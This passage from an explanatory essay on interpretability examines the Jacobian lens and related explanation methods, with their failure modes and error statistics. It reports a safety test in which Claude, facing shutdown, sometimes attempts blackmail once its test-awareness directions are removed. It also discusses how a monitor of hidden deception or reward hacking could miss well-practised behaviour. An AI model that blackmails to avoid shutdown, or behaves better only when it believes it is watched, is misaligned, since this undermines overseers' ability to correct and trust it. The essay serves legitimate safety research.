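A reader's comment on the review reports an unreviewed test with better controls. The commenter used the lens on Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model silently followed a hint in its prompt. The detector scored 0.746 on new data, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies, a smaller improvement than the margin the commenter had set in advance. As a control, the commenter removed the hints but kept the labels from the matching hinted prompts. The detector then scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659, which the commenter describes as chance. But if 0.5 is guessing, as it is for most such scores, the interval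 excludes chance. Something the paired prompts shared, such as the difficulty of the question, would then account for part of the detector's apparent success.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. Nanda reports that the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at finding reward hacking and unexpected switches of language. He is unsure that the answers used for scoring were correct. If an answer is wrong, a hit can be scored as a false alarm, or a miss as a correct negative, so this comparison gives less reliable error rates than a test with a planted disposition would.

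### Networks with random weights

When nobody knows the right explanation, a researcher can test an explanation method by breaking the model and checking whether the explanation changes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working down. For some methods, the explanations of the broken and trained networks were similar, both by eye and by rank correlation. If a method highlights the same pixels regardless of what the network has learned, those highlights aren't evidence of what it learned.

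Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, traced the result for Integrated Gradients to how Adebayo and colleagues had compared the explanations. The images were handwritten digits on a black background, and the baseline was an all-black image. Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0 to any pixel that is the same in the image and the baseline, whatever the network does. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black, so the explanations for any two networks have the same score at most pixels.

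A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two long lists of scores share a fraction $z$ of zeros and have unrelated positive values everywhere else. With tied scores given their average rank, the rank correlation between the lists is about

$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

Two unrelated explanations get 0.86 on this measure when half of the scores are zeros and 0.98 when 80% are, so they can look almost identical.

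When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. It didn't fall further because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by the pixel's brightness, which is the same for both networks. Multiplying two random vectors by the same image gave an average correlation of 0.424. Adebayo and colleagues had also discarded the signs of the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly restored the signs, the correlation fell to 0, even with the black pixels included.

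The pictures had similar problems. They left out the signs of the scores, so a pixel that counted for the answer looked the same as one that counted against it. Stretching every picture to the full range of brightness also hid that the total of the scores had shrunk towards 0 in the randomised networks.

The reply covers one method on one set of images, and Sundararajan and Taly say they haven't shown that the methods are trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues replaced their short paper with a longer one that addressed the objections. In the longer paper, plain gradients passed the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. The original criticism therefore applies to some local methods but not to all of them. The dispute also shows that a similarity score needs to be compared with the score for explanations that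 have nothing in common.

A researcher could apply the same idea to the Jacobian lens by randomising the layers above the one of interest, refitting the lens, and using it on the original activations. If the lens still produced sensible words, they would have to come from the activation and the unembedding matrix, because the later layers' learned computation would be gone. The words might still describe the activation correctly, but they wouldn't be evidence that later layers use it.

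### Explanations that a tiny change can alter

An explanation can also change when the model's answer doesn't. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered images so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The network's prediction stayed the same, but the pixels the explanation marked as important changed considerably.

The gradient of $\max(x, y)$ can change sharply when an input changes slightly. At $(1, 1.01)$ the output is 1.01 and the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so all the credit goes to $y$. Raising $x$ by 0.02 increases the output only to 1.02, but the gradient becomes $(1, 0)$ and all the credit moves to $x$. Both gradients are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from either one that the function depends on a single input throughout the neighbourhood.

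A fragile result is therefore a false alarm only if someone claims it holds beyond the input where it was measured. An easy check is to repeat the measurement on several harmless variants of the prompt, such as paraphrases, and see whether the same concepts come up. This can't detect an error that all the variants share. It also relies on nobody having chosen the prompt to mislead, and someone who controls both the input and the method has a lot of room to pick the explanation they want.

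### Auditing explanations from outside

A job applicant rejected by a company's model may see only the decision and an explanation of it. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many such cases an auditor would need to collect to find out whether the explanations are true. They define a local explanation as a region around an input and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. For example, a gradient gives a linear rule for a small ball around the input. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the inputs in the region. The auditor must estimate the share of explanations that are bad.

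Checking a rule requires other sampled inputs that fall in its region. If the region contains a millionth of all inputs, a sample of a million will include one input from it on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, apart from small corrections, the number of sampled inputs an auditor needs is inversely proportional to the probability of the smallest region. For any auditing procedure that uses fewer, there is a model and a set of explanations on which the procedure gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also give a procedure that succeeds with roughly this many inputs, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

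In high dimensions the regions are usually tiny. If inputs fill a cube evenly, a cube inside it with half the width contains half of the inputs in one dimension but fewer than one in a million in 20 dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a related result for data on three concentric spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For any linear rule applied to a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong on at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball's share of the data shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

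These limits apply to an auditor who can't choose the inputs or look inside the model. A researcher with the weights can generate as many nearby activations as the step-size test requires, but customers can't, and the bounds imply that pooling their cases wouldn't help much. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a trustworthy audit of a high-dimensional model requires more access. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match the model's decisions nearby, and the explanation could still mislead in other ways.

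### Why a readout can miss something

Saturation can cause misses because the slope can be flat even when the effect is large. Other causes of misses remain even when the researcher uses ablations instead of derivatives.

Suppose two components each add 1 to a total, and the output is the total or 1, whichever is smaller. The total is 2, so the output is 1. Removing either component leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who ablated the components one at a time would conclude that both are irrelevant.

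Self-repair is a more active form of redundancy, in which a later component changes its output when an earlier one is removed. Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and component B adds 2, but only when A adds nothing. Removing A lowers the score from 3 to 2, which understates A's usual contribution by two thirds. Removing A while holding B at its usual output lowers the score by the full 3. McGrath and colleagues described self-repair in language models in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. They found it even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might encourage backups.

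Rescaling can produce some of this compensation without any backup. When a block rescales the vector $(3, 4)$ to length 1, it becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. If an ablation sets the first entry to 0, the rescaled vector is $(0, 1)$ instead. The second entry is now a quarter larger, and if it also favours the right answer, the increase makes up for part of the loss. A small effect from an ablation is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't need a component, but much weaker evidence that the component was doing nothing.

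The Jacobian lens also has trouble with words longer than one token, because it has only one direction per token. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", if they appear at all. In a test with 126 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues varied the length of the unspoken concept from one token to four. The lens found one-token concepts well but did sharply worse on longer ones, and averaging the scores of a word's pieces didn't help. Swapping the lens's directions for the first pieces of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" also failed to change the model's answer about a composer's nationality, but swapping the two names' template-lens vectors changed it from "Russian" to "German".

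The template lens did about equally well at every length, but it introduced false alarms. A small set of words ranked high on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, so the researchers deleted them from its vocabulary. They also built an "oracle lens", which trains another model to describe an activation in short phrases. On the blackmail scenario, it produced phrases about exposing the affair, which are much more informative than "black". But the method takes a lot of compute, and its phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in rescaled activations.

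The model's tokeniser can affect what the lens misses. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed that Qwen has single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens ranked high on ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose. Steering against them seemed to make Qwen worse at working out the context, though the results are preliminary. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states. If so, the lens would miss them only because no token has the right meaning.

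Finally, a model can use information without the lens showing the word for it. In one experiment, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, Claude gave an adjective, but "adjective" never reached the lens's top ten while it read the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions. Claude followed the grammar both times, just as it could wrap lines at the right width without the lens showing their length. The lens might also miss deception in a model that had practised it as thoroughly as grammar.

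### The blank first third

The lens's readouts are mostly noise through roughly the first third of Claude's layers. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons and don't claim to know which is right. The early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form the lens can't decode, perhaps because an average Jacobian poorly approximates so much later computation.

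The readout would look much the same in both cases. In the early layers, the J-lens vectors lie mostly in a small subspace, and an extreme version shows what that does. If the subspace had only one dimension, the averaged Jacobian would have the form $J = uv^{\mathsf T}$. Apart from the rescaling, a word with unembedding vector $w$ would get the score

$$w^{\mathsf T}Jh = (w^{\mathsf T}u)(v^{\mathsf T}h).$$

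The activation $h$ affects only the second factor, which is the same for every word, so the lens could produce just two rankings, one the reverse of the other, however much information $h$ contained. The collapse could mean that most early directions do not affect later layers, or that their effects cancel in the average.

The experiment with mixtures of two countries found a sharp switch without using the lens, which suggests that something in the model does change at about the depth where the readouts start to make sense. That doesn't mean the earlier layers are empty. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the lens after only a few layers. The cleaner early readouts reported for the R-lens also point to a fault in the method, if the additional words are correct.

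A better test would look for concepts that the model infers early, rather than words in the prompt, whose embeddings are present from the start. The researcher could estimate the direction of an inferred concept without the lens, as Gurnee and colleagues did for China, and swap it for another at an early layer. If the answer changed to match but the lens showed nothing at that layer, the lens would have missed something that the model was using. If swaps worked only from the layer where the lens also began to work, that would support the view that the concept wasn't there earlier, although both methods could miss a concept in a nonlinear form.

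### The test-awareness audit

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", as if Claude had recognised that the situation was a test.

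To test whether this recognition affected Claude's behavior, the researchers collected related words that had reached the lens's top 20 somewhere in six versions of the scenario. They removed the J-lens directions for these words at every position in the workspace layers, and ran each version 30 times with and without the edit.

| | Ordinary runs | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
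| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the edit had no effect and all 360 runs were independent, the chance that all 13 attempts would fall among the edited runs would be about 1 in 10,000. Runs that share a prompt aren't quite independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. Claude still refused in most of the edited runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only one of its reasons for behaving well.

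Nanda suggests that part of the result may arise simply because the edit stopped Claude from writing words like "test", since a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may go on to behave differently. But he points out that the roughly 52 ordinary runs in which Claude didn't mention a test contained no blackmail either. About 175 of the edited runs didn't mention a test, and if all 13 blackmail attempts were among them, the rate was 7.4%. At that rate, 52 runs would contain no attempt only about 2% of the time. The edit therefore probably did more than stop Claude from mentioning the test, although the ordinary runs in which Claude didn't mention it may differ in other ways.

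Two controls would help settle this. One would forbid the same words in Claude's output without changing its activations. The other would remove equally active directions for unrelated words, to check whether any disturbance of this size makes blackmail more likely.

Even with those controls, the experiment would support only a causal role for the directions that the lens found. It wouldn't show that Claude is unaware of being in a test when the lens shows no sign of that awareness. Because the researchers began with words that the lens had shown, they couldn't count the cases it missed. With all the selected directions removed, Claude still stated in about five of the 180 runs that the scenario was a test, so it must have had some other way of representing or recovering the idea.

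Gurnee and colleagues likewise do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misaligned plans. They mention that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space and that a plan's central concept might lack a single-token name.

The same word list would raise false alarms in other settings. "Fictional" often ranks high when Claude plays a character, which has nothing to do with being tested. In another of Anthropic's audits, "hiding" appeared before Claude received the wrong result it later concealed, apparently because its instructions described tool calls as private. Mentioning a concept in the prompt was often enough to make it appear in the lens while Claude copied an unrelated sentence. A monitor that flagged every transcript with "blackmail" in the readout would therefore probably flag an ordinary news article about blackmail.

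### What a count of errors allows

Suppose a researcher tries a method on 50 cases with a known hidden concept, and it finds all 50. If the true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

If a method finds all of 50 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A single miss in 50 would raise this upper limit to about 9%. For zero misses in $n$ cases, the limit is approximately $3/n$. To bring it below 1%, the method would have to find all of 299 cases.

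The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the method will meet in use. If the question is whether the method would work on another model, fifty prompts to one altered model are closer to one case than to fifty. A method could also detect every one-token concept and miss nearly all other concepts.

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common the problem is. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain hidden deception, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 90 deceptive transcripts and 495 that contain no hidden deception.

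| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No deception | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. A detector with these rates could still be useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for deciding that a particular model has lied.

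A clean readout is more informative in this example. It lowers the chance of deception from 1% to about 0.1%, since only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged transcripts contain deception. This reduction depends on the detector's 90% hit rate. If the detector caught only 20% of deceptions, perhaps because the model had practised them until they no longer reached the J-space, 80 would remain among 9,485 unflagged transcripts. A clean readout would then lower the chance of deception only from 1% to 0.84%.

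The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one test. A lens produces a readout for every layer and position, so a transcript of 1,000 tokens read at 10 layers gives 10,000 chances for a suspicious word to appear. If each readout had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and the errors were independent, 63% of harmless transcripts would contain at least one false alarm. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring readouts tend to agree, but researchers who intend to flag whole transcripts should measure the rate per transcript.

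Combining methods can make a flag much more reliable. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 77% of the transcripts flagged by both would contain deception. Nanda recommends using several unreliable techniques to check one another, but he notes that the Jacobian lens and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, both rely on the structure of the model's embeddings. If they tend to make mistakes on the same transcripts, the improvement will be smaller, and measuring it requires cases with known answers.
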